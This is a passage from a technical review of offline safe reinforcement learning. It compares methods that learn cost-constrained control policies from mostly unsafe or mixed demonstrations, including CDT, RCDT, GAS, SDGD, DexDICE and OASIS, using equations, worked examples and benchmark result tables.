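The "pairwise comparisons" method learns a reward that ranks single unlabelled trajectories above unsafe ones. It did much better than SafeMIL on PointCircle2, a result that the argument for bags does not explain.

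A policy with a value near zero can still exceed the cost limit κ. In Gong and colleagues' tests on the full datasets, COptiDICE itself exceeded the limit on five of these six tasks. On PointButton1, it had a higher cost here than a plain behavior-cloned policy.

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) attributes SafeDICE's weak results to its assumption that every unlabelled trajectory has either a low or a high cost. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the unlabelled data in the SafeMIL tests fit that assumption and SafeDICE still did badly.

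OSIL allows intermediate costs. It learns a step cost by comparing short unsafe and unlabelled segments, then trains a cost critic $Q_c$ on the result. The policy minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim U}[\log\pi(a|s)] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[Q_c(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big]$$

where U is the unlabelled data, $s_0$ is a starting state and α increases when the policy's actions look more costly than the recorded ones. The cloning term takes the place of a reward, which makes sense only if the unlabelled trajectories have high returns. OSIL therefore uses only trajectories with returns above a 50% threshold. On PointCircle2, this left 673 unlabelled trajectories, alongside 50 unsafe examples from the most costly 30%.

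Across the same six tasks, OSIL's costs were close to those of CDT trained with the true rewards and costs. OSIL's average result was about 2.8 times better than the best alternative's. On PointCircle2, its performance declined gradually as the number of unsafe examples fell from 50 to five. It also declined as the share of mislabelled examples rose, but OSIL still beat the alternatives at 20%.

Both the choice and the number of unsafe examples matter. Burnwal and colleagues also tried examples with high costs and *low* returns on PointCircle2 and PointGoal1, with unlabelled data that covered every kind of behaviour. No method learned a safe policy. Most of the unlabelled trajectories had high returns, and the examples did not include the high-return, high-cost behaviour that the policy needed to avoid. For a tempting dataset, low-return unsafe examples are therefore a poor substitute for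 high-return ones.

### Imitating experts while avoiding bad examples

Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, combine a few expert demonstrations with a few undesirable ones and a large unlabelled dataset. Their method, ContraDICE, minimises

$$D_{KL}(d\,\|\,d_G) - \alpha D_{KL}(d\,\|\,d_B)$$

where d is the distribution of states and actions under the new policy, $d_G$ is the distribution in the good demonstrations and $d_B$ is the distribution in the bad ones. Minimising a difference between two divergences is usually hard, because the objective may have several separate low points. Hoang and colleagues prove that it is convex, and so has no misleading low points, if "expert demonstrations outweigh undesirable demonstrations".

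The word "outweigh" refers to the coefficient α and not to the number of demonstrations. Expanding the divergences gives

$$(1-\alpha)\sum d\log d \;-\; \sum d\log d_G \;+\; \alpha\sum d\log d_B$$

where each sum runs over all states and actions. The last two terms are linear in d, and the first is convex if α is at most 1. The size of either dataset does not appear in the condition, so a large unsafe majority does not rule the method out.

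The number of good demonstrations still affects how accurately the learner can estimate $d_G$. ContraDICE uses classifiers to estimate density ratios and weights each step by

$$\left(\frac{d_G}{d_U}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\left(\frac{d_B}{d_U}\right)^{-\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}$$

If α is 0.5, an estimate of $d_G/d_U$ that is 10% too high makes the weight 21% too high. If α is 0.9, the same error multiplies the weight by 2.6. The method therefore becomes much less reliable as α approaches its limit of 1.

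Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE with one expert trajectory and ten bad ones. In the locomotion tasks, the unlabelled data was an entire dataset of random or mediocre behaviour plus 30 more expert trajectories. ContraDICE had an average score of 94.1 across 18 datasets from locomotion, robotic-hand and kitchen tasks, compared with 78.8 without the bad examples. Adding more bad trajectories generally helped.

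These results show that a learner can benefit from bad examples even when they outnumber good ones, but not that it becomes safer. The scores measure return, and the bad trajectories were unskilled rather than dangerous. In a tempting dataset, the unsafe trajectories would be the ones with high returns.

### Limiting where the policy may act

DexDICE, by Seo and colleagues, uses a few safe examples instead of unsafe ones. It learns from ten safe trajectories, ten high-return trajectories that may be unsafe, and the full dataset without labels. It makes the policy's distribution d as close as possible to that of the high-return trajectories, $d_P$, but allows only state-action pairs that also occur in safe behaviour:

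$$\min_d\ D_{KL}(d\,\|\,d_P) \quad \text{subject to}\quad \text{supp}(d)\subseteq\text{supp}(d_S)$$

The support of a distribution, supp, is the set of pairs with probability above zero. The constraint therefore limits which pairs the policy may visit, but not how often it visits them. Suppose cautious drivers overtake at 1% of opportunities on a clear road and fast drivers at 60%. A penalty for departing from the cautious drivers' distribution would keep overtaking rare. DexDICE lets the policy overtake at 60% of opportunities, because the cautious drivers have shown that overtaking there is acceptable.

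To find the safe support, DexDICE relies on *positive–unlabelled learning*, which trains a classifier from known positive examples and a mixture of unlabelled positives and negatives. The positives here are steps from the safe trajectories. Treating all the unlabelled steps as unsafe would be wrong, since some come from safe trajectories too. Seo and colleagues use the same mixture equation as SafeDICE, but solve it for the ratio of unsafe to safe:

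$$\frac{d_N}{d_S} = \frac{1}{1-p}\,\frac{d_U}{d_S} - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 2% of the data are safe, this becomes

$$\frac{d_N}{d_S} = 1.0204\,\frac{d_U}{d_S} - 0.0204$$

If 2% of the unlabelled data are safe, a step that is five times as common in the unlabelled data as in the safe data is 5.08 times as common in the unsafe data as in the safe data. If half the unlabelled data were safe, it would be 9 times as common. With few safe trajectories, the unlabelled data are almost all unsafe, so comparing them with safe examples works well. SafeDICE compares them with unsafe examples, which is harder because the two sets are nearly alike.

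DexDICE does not need the value of p. The formula always increases with $d_U/d_S$, so ranking steps by their estimated $d_S/d_U$ ranks them by safety. The method sets a threshold that rejects about 1% of the steps in the safe demonstrations, then accepts every step in the dataset that scores at or above it. It uses these decisions to calculate weights that satisfy the flow condition, which links each step to the steps that follow, and clones the behavior in the weighted data.

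Seo and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions, with high probability an ideal policy confined to the estimated support never enters the unsafe region. One assumption is that every step in the safe demonstrations is harmless, which may not hold in DSRL, where safe trajectories can contain a few violations. The cloned policy also gives some probability to every action, so it does not stay strictly within the support.

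On the 38 DSRL tasks, DexDICE kept average cost within the limit on 31. The table compares it with DemoDICE-S, a variant that stays close to the safe demonstrations' distribution:

| Simulator | DexDICE: safe tasks | DexDICE: reward / normalised cost | DemoDICE-S: safe tasks | DemoDICE-S: reward / normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 17 of 21 | 0.37 / 0.71 | 18 of 21 | 0.27 / 0.68 |
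| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 7 of 8 | 0.59 / 0.63 | 5 of 8 | 0.46 / 1.02 |
| MetaDrive | 7 of 9 | 0.50 / 0.69 | 9 of 9 | 0.33 / 0.28 |

DemoDICE-S was safe on 32 tasks, one more than DexDICE, so the support constraint improves reward rather than safety. TraC, which used labels estimated from the same 20 demonstrations, was safe on 29 tasks but had lower average rewards, between 0.19 and 0.35.

Seo and colleagues varied the demonstrations on six Circle and velocity tasks. Given ten high-return trajectories, DexDICE stayed safe on average with as few as six safe trajectories but struggled with two. They then used 20 high-return and 20 safe demonstrations and varied their quality. DexDICE performed well until only 5% of the high-return demonstrations, or one in 20, were also safe. A strongly tempting dataset could easily be that extreme, leaving the method little safe, high-return behaviour to copy.

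They also trained a wheeled robot on 114 human-driven episodes, including ten fast and ten cautious ones. DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials without coming too close to an obstacle, and took 16.9 seconds on average. BC-Safe succeeded in eight and took 36.0 seconds. DexDICE was clearly faster, but ten trials are too few to establish a difference in success rates.

### Harmless steps in unsafe trajectories

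The main objection to learning from negative examples is that most steps in an unsafe trajectory may be harmless, so rejecting the whole trajectory can discard useful behaviour.

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes an existing policy with plentiful safe data and a few unsafe trajectories, the reverse of a dataset that is mostly unsafe. In its tasks, the safe and unsafe trajectories overlapped by roughly 70%. The method assumes that an action from a safe trajectory is better than the policy's own choice in the same state, and that an action from an unsafe trajectory is worse. On HalfCheetah, the cost labels contradicted about 70% of these comparisons early in training and 62% later. On Walker2d, the figure fell from 54% to 38%.

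Comparing how often a step appears in good and bad demonstrations reduces the problem of rejecting harmless steps. In ContraDICE's weight formula, if a step is equally common in both, the two ratios are equal and the weight is $d_G/d_U$, so the bad examples have no effect on it. TraC is less exact. Desirable trajectories raise the probability of a shared step and undesirable ones lower it, and how far these effects cancel depends on the class weights and on how well the policy already separates the two sets. TraC still did better with the undesirable trajectories than without them in its three-task test, so the benefit of including them outweighed any harm from rejecting harmless steps.

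The evidence for weighting individual steps instead of whole trajectories is weak. Burnwal and colleagues compared the two in SafeMIL and found similar results on both tasks they tested, with step weights slightly better on Swimmer and trajectory weights slightly better on PointGoal1.

When Seo and colleagues cloned every step that DexDICE's classifier accepted as safe, without the flow condition, the policy was safe on only 19 of 38 tasks. When they cloned the steps that looked both safe and high-return, the policy was safe on only three. These failures fit Haroon and Fleming's finding that selecting or weighting steps separately can break up the sequences that avoid hazards, although the simpler methods differ from DexDICE in more than one way.

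## Policies that are given return and cost targets

A policy can learn from every trajectory, safe or unsafe, if it receives the trajectory's return and cost as inputs. In a driving dataset, an unsafe trajectory is then an accurate example of how to drive at a high cost. After training, the user sets the return input to a high value and the cost input to at most κ. This works only to the extent that the data cover trajectories with both high return and low cost.

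### The constrained decision transformer

CDT, the standard method of this kind, comes from Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. At each step t, the network receives the current state and two targets:

$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{i\ge t} r_i, \qquad \hat{C}_t = \sum_{i\ge t} c_i$$

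During training, the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) takes as its targets the total reward and cost still to come in the recorded trajectory. It also receives the states, actions and targets of the last few steps. It outputs a normal distribution over actions, and training makes the recorded action more probable. A small entropy bonus discourages overfitting. CDT is therefore behaviour cloning with extra inputs, and it needs neither a cost critic nor a Lagrange multiplier.

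Before the policy runs, a person sets the initial return and cost targets. After each step, the program subtracts the reward from the return target and the cost from the cost target. If a car starts with a target return of 80 and a target cost of 10, and the first step brings a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, the next targets are 78 and 9. One trained model can work with many values of the cost limit κ, whereas a method trained for a fixed limit needs retraining for each new value.

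### Targets that no trajectory reached

The targets in training always come from a real trajectory, but a user can ask for a return and cost that are impossible to achieve together. Suppose the best recorded drive with a cost of at most 20 has a return of 0.6, and a user asks for a return of 0.9 at a cost of 20. The policy must miss at least one target, and plain cloning does not ensure that it misses the return target rather than exceeding the cost limit. Bai and colleagues attribute this problem to the training objective, which treats both targets as values to match, although only the cost is a limit.

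CDT addresses this by adding relabelled trajectories to the data. The procedure draws a cost κ at random, and then a return ρ higher than any recorded at that cost. It finds τ\*, the trajectory with the highest return among those with a cost of at most κ, and adds a copy with shifted targets:

$$\hat{R}'_t = \hat{R}_t + \big(\rho - R(\tau^*)\big), \qquad \hat{C}'_t = \hat{C}_t + \big(\kappa - C(\tau^*)\big)$$

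If τ\* has a return of 0.6 and a cost of 15, the copy for the impossible request starts with a return target of 0.9 and a cost target of 20, and ends with 0.3 and 5 left over. The policy learns to respond to such requests with the best drive within the cost limit. B2R later applied the same cost shift to every safe trajectory.

Liu and colleagues tested CDT on five Run and Circle tasks at κ = 10:

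| Method | Average reward | Average normalised cost | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.83 | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| CDT without relabelling | 0.85 | 1.54 | 0 of 5 |
| CDT with a single predicted action | 0.86 | 4.55 | 1 of 5 |
| Earlier decision transformer plus a cost target | 0.86 | 4.42 | 0 of 5 |
| BC-Safe | 0.71 | 0.39 | 5 of 5 |

They also held the cost target fixed and raised the return target. Without relabelling, the actual cost rose until it exceeded the limit, but with relabelling the policy stayed safe.

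These datasets were unusually favourable because Liu and colleagues evened out the data by dividing the plot of return against cost into cells and keeping a fixed number of trajectories from each. If a dataset had only 20 trajectories that met the cost limit, every relabelled example for that limit would be a copy of one of those 20. Relabelling would teach the policy which trajectories to prefer without adding any new driving data.

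When a dataset has few safe trajectories, it is also harder to tell skill from luck. A careless driver with an easy start can produce the best safe trajectory in the dataset, and relabelling would then copy it many times. To reduce this risk, Liu and colleagues filter out outliers and draw the copies from several trajectories near the best one. But when safe trajectories are scarce, the best one may have no near neighbours, and a filter may remove a skilful drive because it is rare.

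Other methods use a model to set the return target. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Safe Policy Learning from Multi-task Data with Constraint Prioritized Decision Transformer*, object to setting return targets by hand, and their method generates them from the cost target. Ni, You and colleagues (2026), in *CORMA*, extend the idea to tasks with several cost limits. For each limit, a separate network predicts a distribution of attainable returns from the remaining budget, and the method combines the predictions. They found that CDT severely violated the limits when given combinations unlike those in its data.

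### How a rare target changes the policy

With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, CDT learns the policy

$$\pi_F(a|s) = \beta(a|s)\,\frac{P(F\,|\,s,a)}{P(F\,|\,s)}$$

where β is the behaviour policy and F is the requested pair of return and cost. The fraction measures how much an action raises the chance of achieving the pair.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recorded drivers brake at a corner, and ten of them go on to achieve the requested return and cost. Of the 950 who don't brake, one achieves them by luck. CDT then brakes with probability 10/11, or 91%, although only 5% of the drivers did. Conditioning on the right targets can therefore produce safe behavior even when a large majority of the recorded drivers are unsafe.

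That answer is based on only 11 drives. If ten reckless drivers had been lucky instead of one, CDT would brake half the time. If no driver had met both targets, the formula would divide zero by zero, and the policy's behaviour would depend on how the network extrapolates from other targets. So asking for a high return at a low cost can fail even when the data contain many high-return trajectories and many low-cost ones.

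### The coverage theorem

Bai and colleagues turned this dependence into a theorem about return–cost coverage. They extended a result for return alone by Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*. Besides unlimited data and a flexible network, the theorem makes three assumptions:

- *Coverage:* from every starting state, the behaviour policy achieves the requested pair with probability at least $\alpha_F$, which is above zero.
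- *Near determinism:* at each step, the reward, cost or next state departs from a fixed rule with probability at most ε.
- *Consistency:* the targets fall by exactly the reward and cost of each step.

If $F_R$ and $F_C$ are the return and cost targets, $J_R$ and $J_C$ are the policy's expected return and cost, H is the number of steps and K is a constant, then

$$\mathbb{E}[F_R] - J_R \le K\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_F}+2\right)H^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[F_C] - J_C \le K\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_F}+2\right)H^2$$

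The term in brackets rises from 4 at 50% coverage to 102 at 1%, which multiplies the bound by about 25. The bound is larger at low coverage because lucky drives can make up more of the examples for a target. If 1% of drives achieve the pair and half of those are reckless drives that happened to avoid a crash, half of the examples for that target show reckless driving. If 50% of drives achieved the pair, the same number of lucky drives would make up only 1% of the examples.

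The bound is loose over long episodes. With K = 1, ε = 0.0001 and 200 steps, it is 16 at 50% coverage and 408 at 1% coverage. If each step costs at most 1, the total cost can't exceed 200, so a bound of 408 gives no information.

When ε is zero, the bound is zero at any positive coverage, even one in a million. In a deterministic setting, every drive that achieved the target return and cost did so through its actions, so copying those actions achieves them again. Because the theorem assumes unlimited data, it leaves out the most obvious difficulty with a small safe fraction, which is learning from a handful of examples. In a nearly deterministic simulator, that difficulty could matter more than luck.

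The coverage and consistency assumptions are stricter than they look. If returns are continuous, the probability of any exact value is usually zero, so the coverage condition makes sense only for rounded returns. Consistency requires the state to record how much cost the policy has already incurred. Otherwise, two routes from the same start to the same junction, one with a collision and one without, would need different targets in the same state.

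As printed, the second inequality limits how far the policy's cost can fall below its target, but safety requires a limit on how far the cost can rise above it. Bai and colleagues prove the inequality for return and write only that the proof for cost is analogous.

Their argument nevertheless supports both directions. It splits the gap into two parts. One part comes from random departures from the fixed rule, and the proof bounds its absolute value. The other comes from action sequences that would miss the target even without such departures. The proof limits their probability and multiplies it by the largest possible gap, H, whichever way they miss. Taking absolute values throughout, and assuming that each step costs at most 1, gives

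$$\left|J_C - \mathbb{E}[F_C]\right| \le K\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_F}+2\right)H^2$$

One step of the printed proof needs repair in either direction. The step adds an error to the probability of each action sequence but counts that error only once across all the sequences. Bounding the total probability of the sequences that miss the target appears to fix this.

### Adding a cost penalty and value guidance

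RCDT, the method that Bai and colleagues built on this analysis, adds three terms to CDT. One is the trajectory weight $W_\tau$, which favours high return and low cost. The other two come from critics:

$$-\sum_{\tau}\sum_t W_\tau \log \pi(a_t|\cdot) \;-\; \eta\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s,a)] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[Q_c(s,a)]$$

Q predicts the return that follows an action, so the second term guides the policy towards actions with high predicted returns. $Q_c$ is a cost critic, and λ is an adaptive penalty that rises when the predicted cost is above a reference level. Bai and colleagues set this level to 10 in all their experiments, regardless of the cost limit they later gave the policy.

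These terms bring back the dependence on critics that CDT avoids. The update for λ also uses a questionable estimate, the average of $Q_c$ over the steps of a short trajectory segment. $Q_c$ predicts only the remaining cost, which shrinks as the episode goes on. If a drive has a total cost of 18 spread evenly over its steps, the average remaining cost is about 9. With a cost limit of 10, λ would then fall even though the drive exceeds the limit.

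On the three velocity tasks where they tested the trajectory weights, Bai and colleagues also removed the other two additions, one at a time. The table gives reward and normalised cost:

| Version | Swimmer | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.63 / 0.30 | 0.61 / 0.22 | 0.79 / 0.03 |
| RCDT without the cost penalty | 0.68 / 0.82 | 0.80 / 0.54 | 0.80 / 0.08 |
| RCDT without value guidance | 0.66 / 0.49 | 0.77 / 0.52 | 0.78 / 0.01 |
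| Full RCDT | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.45 | 0.80 / 0.01 |

The cost penalty lowered cost without lowering reward, and value guidance raised reward slightly. But CDT was already safe on all three tasks, and its costs were lower than RCDT's on two of them. The main gain from the two additions on these tasks was higher reward on Hopper.

The broader comparison gives better evidence on safety. Across 34 DSRL tasks, with costs averaged over three limits, RCDT was safe on 29 and CDT on 23. On five of those 29 tasks, RCDT's normalised cost was 0.98 or 0.99, which leaves almost no margin.

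### RCDT on skewed data

Bai and colleagues also trained both methods on deliberately skewed data from five velocity tasks. They ranked the trajectories by return and kept only the top and bottom 30%, 20% or 10%. HopperVel, the Hopper velocity task, gave the clearest difference:

| Share kept at each end | RCDT: reward / cost | CDT: reward / cost | Clone of all kept data: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
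| Full dataset | 0.80 / 0.45 | 0.61 / 0.22 | 0.65 / 6.39 |
| 30% | 0.70 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.43 | 0.33 / 5.63 |
| 20% | 0.66 / 0.86 | 0.24 / 1.50 | 0.17 / 3.65 |
| 10% | 0.63 / 0.66 | 0.37 / 0.27 | 0.53 / 13.82 |

At 20%, CDT became unsafe and lost most of its reward, while RCDT stayed safe. This was the only one of the 15 skewed datasets on which CDT exceeded the cost limit. CDT was safe again at 10%, where the skew was more extreme, so the failure at 20% may be partly due to chance in training. RCDT was safe on all 15 datasets, but its cost was higher than CDT's on 11 of them.

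The experiment does not directly test datasets in which most trajectories are unsafe, because the ranking used return. Keeping the trajectories with the highest and lowest returns could raise or lower the safe fraction, and Bai and colleagues do not report that fraction for these datasets. A direct test would remove safe trajectories while holding κ fixed.

A companion experiment shows that return can be a misleading stand-in. Bai and colleagues discarded the trajectories with the highest returns and kept the bottom 80%, 70% or 60%. On Swimmer, the normalised cost of a policy trained by plain behaviour cloning fell from 4.72 on the full data to 0.85 on the bottom 60%, probably because many of the discarded "expert" trajectories were unsafe. RCDT was again safe on all 15 datasets, and CDT on 14.

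### Estimating the best attainable return

CDT learns from whole trajectories and has limited ability to stitch good segments together. *Safe Decision Transformer with Learning-based Constraints* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) addresses this by relabeling trajectories with learned value functions. GAS instead works with segments and avoids bootstrapping.

In GAS, Liu and colleagues replace the transformer with a simpler network that takes the current state, the targets and the time left as input. They had found that CDT performed about as well on CarCircle when given only the current step as when given ten.

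GAS first labels each recorded step with the return and cost of every segment that starts there, not only with the totals up to the end of the episode. Suppose a car drives quickly and safely for 100 steps and then crashes. CDT treats the first step as an example of unsafe driving, while GAS also uses it as an example of driving well for the next 100 steps.

This benefit is limited because a segment must be as long as the time left in the episode. In a 200-step episode, only complete 200-step trajectories qualify at the start, but any 100-step segment qualifies halfway through. GAS can use good segments late in an episode more easily than it can plan a new route from the beginning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that GAS selects good segments from safe data and does not build new safe trajectories by combining safe and unsafe data.

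GAS then relabels each segment with a randomly drawn return target and cost limit. The return target is within 10% of the segment's true return, and the cost limit is between its true cost and the highest cost in the dataset. A segment with a cost of 5 can therefore serve as an example for a limit of 5, 20 or 60, but never for a limit below 5.

Two *goal functions* then replace the person's guess about what is possible. One estimates the highest return attainable from a state within the limit, and the other estimates the cost that goes with it. GAS trains the first by *expectile regression*, which minimises

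$$\left|\alpha - \mathbb{1}(A<0)\right|A^2$$

where A is the segment's return minus the current estimate, and $\mathbb{1}(A<0)$ is 1 if A is negative and 0 otherwise. GAS counts the return as zero if the predicted cost breaks the limit. With α = 0.8, a return above the estimate gets four times the weight of one below it, so the estimate settles between the average and the maximum.

Suppose that timid segments with a return of 0.3 and brisk, lawful ones with a return of 0.6 both satisfy the limit:

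| Share of brisk segments | Average return | GAS estimate, α = 0.8 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Keeping the estimate below the maximum protects GAS from lucky segments, but it also gives less weight to skilful driving that is rare. A large number of timid segments lowers the estimate. Reckless segments don't lower it in the same way, because relabelling never uses them as examples for a limit they broke.

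Finally, the policy receives the estimated goals as inputs and learns to imitate the recorded actions. Segments that exceed the estimated return get four times the weight of the others, and those whose predicted cost exceeds the limit get zero weight. A separate sampling rule favours high returns at each cost level.

Liu and colleagues tested GAS at tight limits, which they define as 10%, 20% and 30% of the highest cost in each dataset. Averaged over the three limits, GAS was safe on all 12 tasks and CDT on four:

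| Task | Limits | CDT: reward / normalised cost | GAS: reward / normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 8, 16, 24 | 0.33 / 1.16 | 0.33 / 0.62 |
| AntCircle | 20, 40, 60 | 0.54 / 1.46 | 0.52 / 0.96 |
| DroneRun | 14, 28, 42 | 0.61 / 1.01 | 0.60 / 0.22 |
| CarCircle1 | 25, 50, 75 | 0.71 / 2.25 | 0.56 / 0.62 |
| CarCircle2 | 40, 80, 120 | 0.72 / 2.26 | 0.50 / 0.74 |

On the first three tasks, GAS became safe with almost no loss of reward. On the two CarCircle tasks, it earned between a fifth and a third less reward than CDT. The "tight" limits for CarCircle2 are looser than the usual DSRL limits of 20, 40 and 80. An average can also hide violations at the strictest limit.

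Other tests support the main components of GAS. With α = 0.5, which makes the estimate an ordinary average, GAS performed much like CDT. With α = 0.99, it became unsafe on DroneRun, which fits the concern about lucky segments. Removing the segment labels lowered reward in most cases and led to violations when limits were tight. Without relabelling, GAS was safe only for a narrow range of return targets.

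### Separating cost from reward in a diffusion policy

A *diffusion model* generates data by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. A diffusion policy uses such a model to generate a short plan, carries out the first few actions and then plans again. If it guides the plan towards high reward and low cost at once, the two goals conflict as they do in CDT.

Chen and colleagues handle the two differently in Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion (SDGD). Their target distribution is

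$$p^*(\tau\,|\,\kappa) \propto p_\beta(\tau)\cdot \mathbb{1}[C(\tau)\le\kappa]\cdot e^{\lambda R(\tau)}$$

where $p_\beta$ is the distribution of trajectories in the data and λ here sets the preference for return. The middle factor is 1 within the limit and 0 outside it, so no amount of return can compensate for a violation. Suppose that 80% of drives are reckless, 18% are timid with a return of 0.3, and 2% are brisk and lawful with a return of 0.6. With λ = 10, the reckless drives disappear and the lawful ones make up 69% of the target distribution. If the data contained no lawful drives, only timid ones would remain.

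SDGD only approximates this distribution. It brings in the cost limit through *classifier-free guidance*. One network learns to remove noise both with and without κ as an input, and the method exaggerates the difference between its two answers:

$$s_{\text{safe}} = (1+w)\,s(\tau,\kappa) - w\,s(\tau,\varnothing)$$

Here, s is the direction in which to adjust the noisy plan, ∅ means that the network receives no limit, and w sets the strength. This method doesn't need a separate cost predictor to estimate the cost of noisy plans, which such predictors did poorly in the same study. A learned reward predictor then adjusts the plan towards higher return.

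That nudge can still steer the plan towards unsafe behaviour, since high return and high cost often occur together. Chen and colleagues relabel the examples that train the reward predictor. If a plan incurs any cost in the few steps the policy carries out before replanning, they subtract a penalty from its reward label that is large enough to rank it below every plan that incurs no cost in those steps. Costs later in the plan carry no penalty, because the next plan may avoid them. The penalty could therefore miss a plan in which a car enters a bend too fast before replanning and leaves the road afterwards.

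Chen and colleagues tested the division of roles by swapping them, so that a predictor guided cost and classifier-free guidance handled reward. The swapped version was unsafe on all five tasks tested, with normalised costs between 1.11 and 9.38, while SDGD was safe on all five. Performance also depends on the strength of each kind of guidance. In a MetaDrive test with the strongest reward guidance, raising w from 1 to 2 reduced normalised cost from 1.84 to 0.87. Raising it to 8 reduced cost to 0.21, but reward fell from 0.51 to 0.31.

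At κ = 10, SDGD was safe on 36 of the 38 DSRL tasks and CDT on 16. SDGD was unsafe on PointCircle1, with a normalised cost of 2.74, and DroneCircle, with 4.56. SDGD stayed safe on some tasks by doing very little. Its rewards on the four Button tasks were between −0.05 and 0.05, and its average reward over all tasks was 0.33, compared with 0.41 for CDT.

These results include the three datasets that are only 9% to 11% safe at this limit:

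| Task | Safe fraction, κ = 10 | CDT: reward / normalised cost | SDGD: reward / normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 9.0% | 0.20 / 0.00 | 0.26 / 0.14 |
| BallCircle | 9.7% | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.49 / 0.81 |
| CarCircle | 11.4% | 0.72 / 0.38 | 0.40 / 0.90 |
| DroneRun | 28.0% | 0.58 / 0.32 | 0.35 / 0.58 |
| CarRun | 46.2% | 0.34 / 1.44 | 0.97 / 0.03 |

CDT was safe on the four datasets with the lowest fractions of safe trajectories but unsafe on CarRun, where nearly half of the trajectories are safe. Haroon and Fleming also found CDT unsafe on CarRun at this cost limit. On these five tasks, a low fraction of safe trajectories did not predict where CDT would be unsafe.

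## Generating synthetic safe trajectories

The methods covered so far learn only from recorded trajectories. A generator creates new ones, which could help when the data contain useful pieces of safe driving but few complete safe drives. OASIS introduced this approach to offline safe learning in 2024. It kept average cost within the limit on six datasets with few safe trajectories, although it sometimes earned little reward. Later generative methods have mostly used standard datasets or addressed a different problem.

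### What a generator can add

Copying or upweighting rare safe drives adds no information about states that those drives never reached. Unsafe drives may contain some of that information. Suppose κ is 0, each drive covers ten stretches of road, and each stretch has an independent 30% chance of a violation. Only 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, of the drives are safe, but 70% of the stretches are free of violations. A model that learns from stretches could combine the violation-free ones into safe drives that are not in the dataset.

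This works less well if the violations are concentrated in one place. If every fast driver leaves the road at the same bend, the data contain no fast, clean way around it. The stretches must also fit together, since a car that finishes one at 100 km/h cannot begin the next at 40 km/h. A clean stretch, like a safe clip, can end just before a crash.

### How diffusion models generate data

A diffusion model learns by repairing damaged examples. During training, the program takes a recorded segment, $x_0$, and mixes it with random noise. Chen and colleagues give the standard formula:

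$$x_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon$$

Here ε is noise drawn from a normal distribution, and $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise level k rises. If $\bar\alpha_k$ is 0.25 and a car is 2 metres from the edge of the road, the noisy value is 1 + 0.87ε. A neural network receives the noisy segment and learns to predict the noise by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_k, y, k)\|^2$$

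where y contains the segment's return and cost. To predict the noise well, the network has to learn which states tend to follow one another.

To generate a segment, the program starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise that the network predicts.

To steer the result, OASIS uses the same classifier-free guidance as SDGD, but with targets, $y_c$, for both return and cost:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_k,\varnothing,k) + w\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_k,y_c,k) - \epsilon_\theta(x_k,\varnothing,k)\big)$$

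Yao and colleagues set w to 2, so if one part of the prediction is 0.3 without targets and 0.5 with them, the program uses 0.7. They train one network to make both kinds of prediction by omitting the targets from its input a quarter of the time.

### How OASIS builds a dataset

OASIS has five steps:

1. Train a diffusion model on 32-step segments of the recorded trajectories, using only their states and the return and cost of each segment.
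2. Train three smaller models on the same data. An *inverse dynamics model* infers the action that led from one state to the next, and the other two models predict a step's reward and cost.
3. Choose a recorded state as a starting point, fill the rest of a segment with noise, and remove the noise in 20 steps while steering towards the desired return and cost.
4. Infer the action between each pair of neighbouring states, then predict the reward and cost. A segment of 32 states gives 31 labelled steps.
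5. Train BCQ-Lag on the generated dataset.

The inverse dynamics model can learn from unsafe drives because brakes work the same way for safe and reckless drivers. If a car slows from 50 km/h to 45 km/h between two states, the model infers how hard the driver braked. If nobody in the data braked that hard, the inferred action is an extrapolation.

OASIS generates only short segments of a drive. Longer routes have to come from BCQ-Lag, whose critics can link a state late in one segment to a similar state early in another. BCQ-Lag stays close to its training data and so favours common actions, which becomes useful if most of the generated actions are safe.

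Someone still has to choose the cost and return targets. Yao and colleagues used three cost targets, all at or below κ, to cover a range of behaviour, and based the return targets on the original data. If a cost target is the total for one segment, a target equal to κ is too loose. A CarCircle episode lasts up to 300 steps, or more than nine segments, so with κ = 20, a cost of κ in each segment would add up to over 180. Low segment targets or BCQ-Lag's penalty must then keep the episode's total cost within κ.

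### Results on tempting data

The main test used the six tempting datasets at κ = 20, with three training runs per method. The table gives reward and normalised cost for OASIS and four alternatives, including FISOR, a diffusion policy designed to avoid all violations.

| Task | BCQ-Lag, original data | BCQ-Lag, autoencoder data | CDT | FISOR | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.51 / 1.96 | 0.25 / 1.40 | 0.35 / 1.56 | 0.17 / 0.04 | 0.28 / 0.79 |
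| CarRun | 0.96 / 2.31 | 0.88 / 0.00 | 0.96 / 0.67 | 0.85 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.02 |
| DroneRun | 0.76 / 5.19 | 0.21 / 2.80 | 0.84 / 7.56 | 0.44 / 2.52 | 0.13 / 0.79 |
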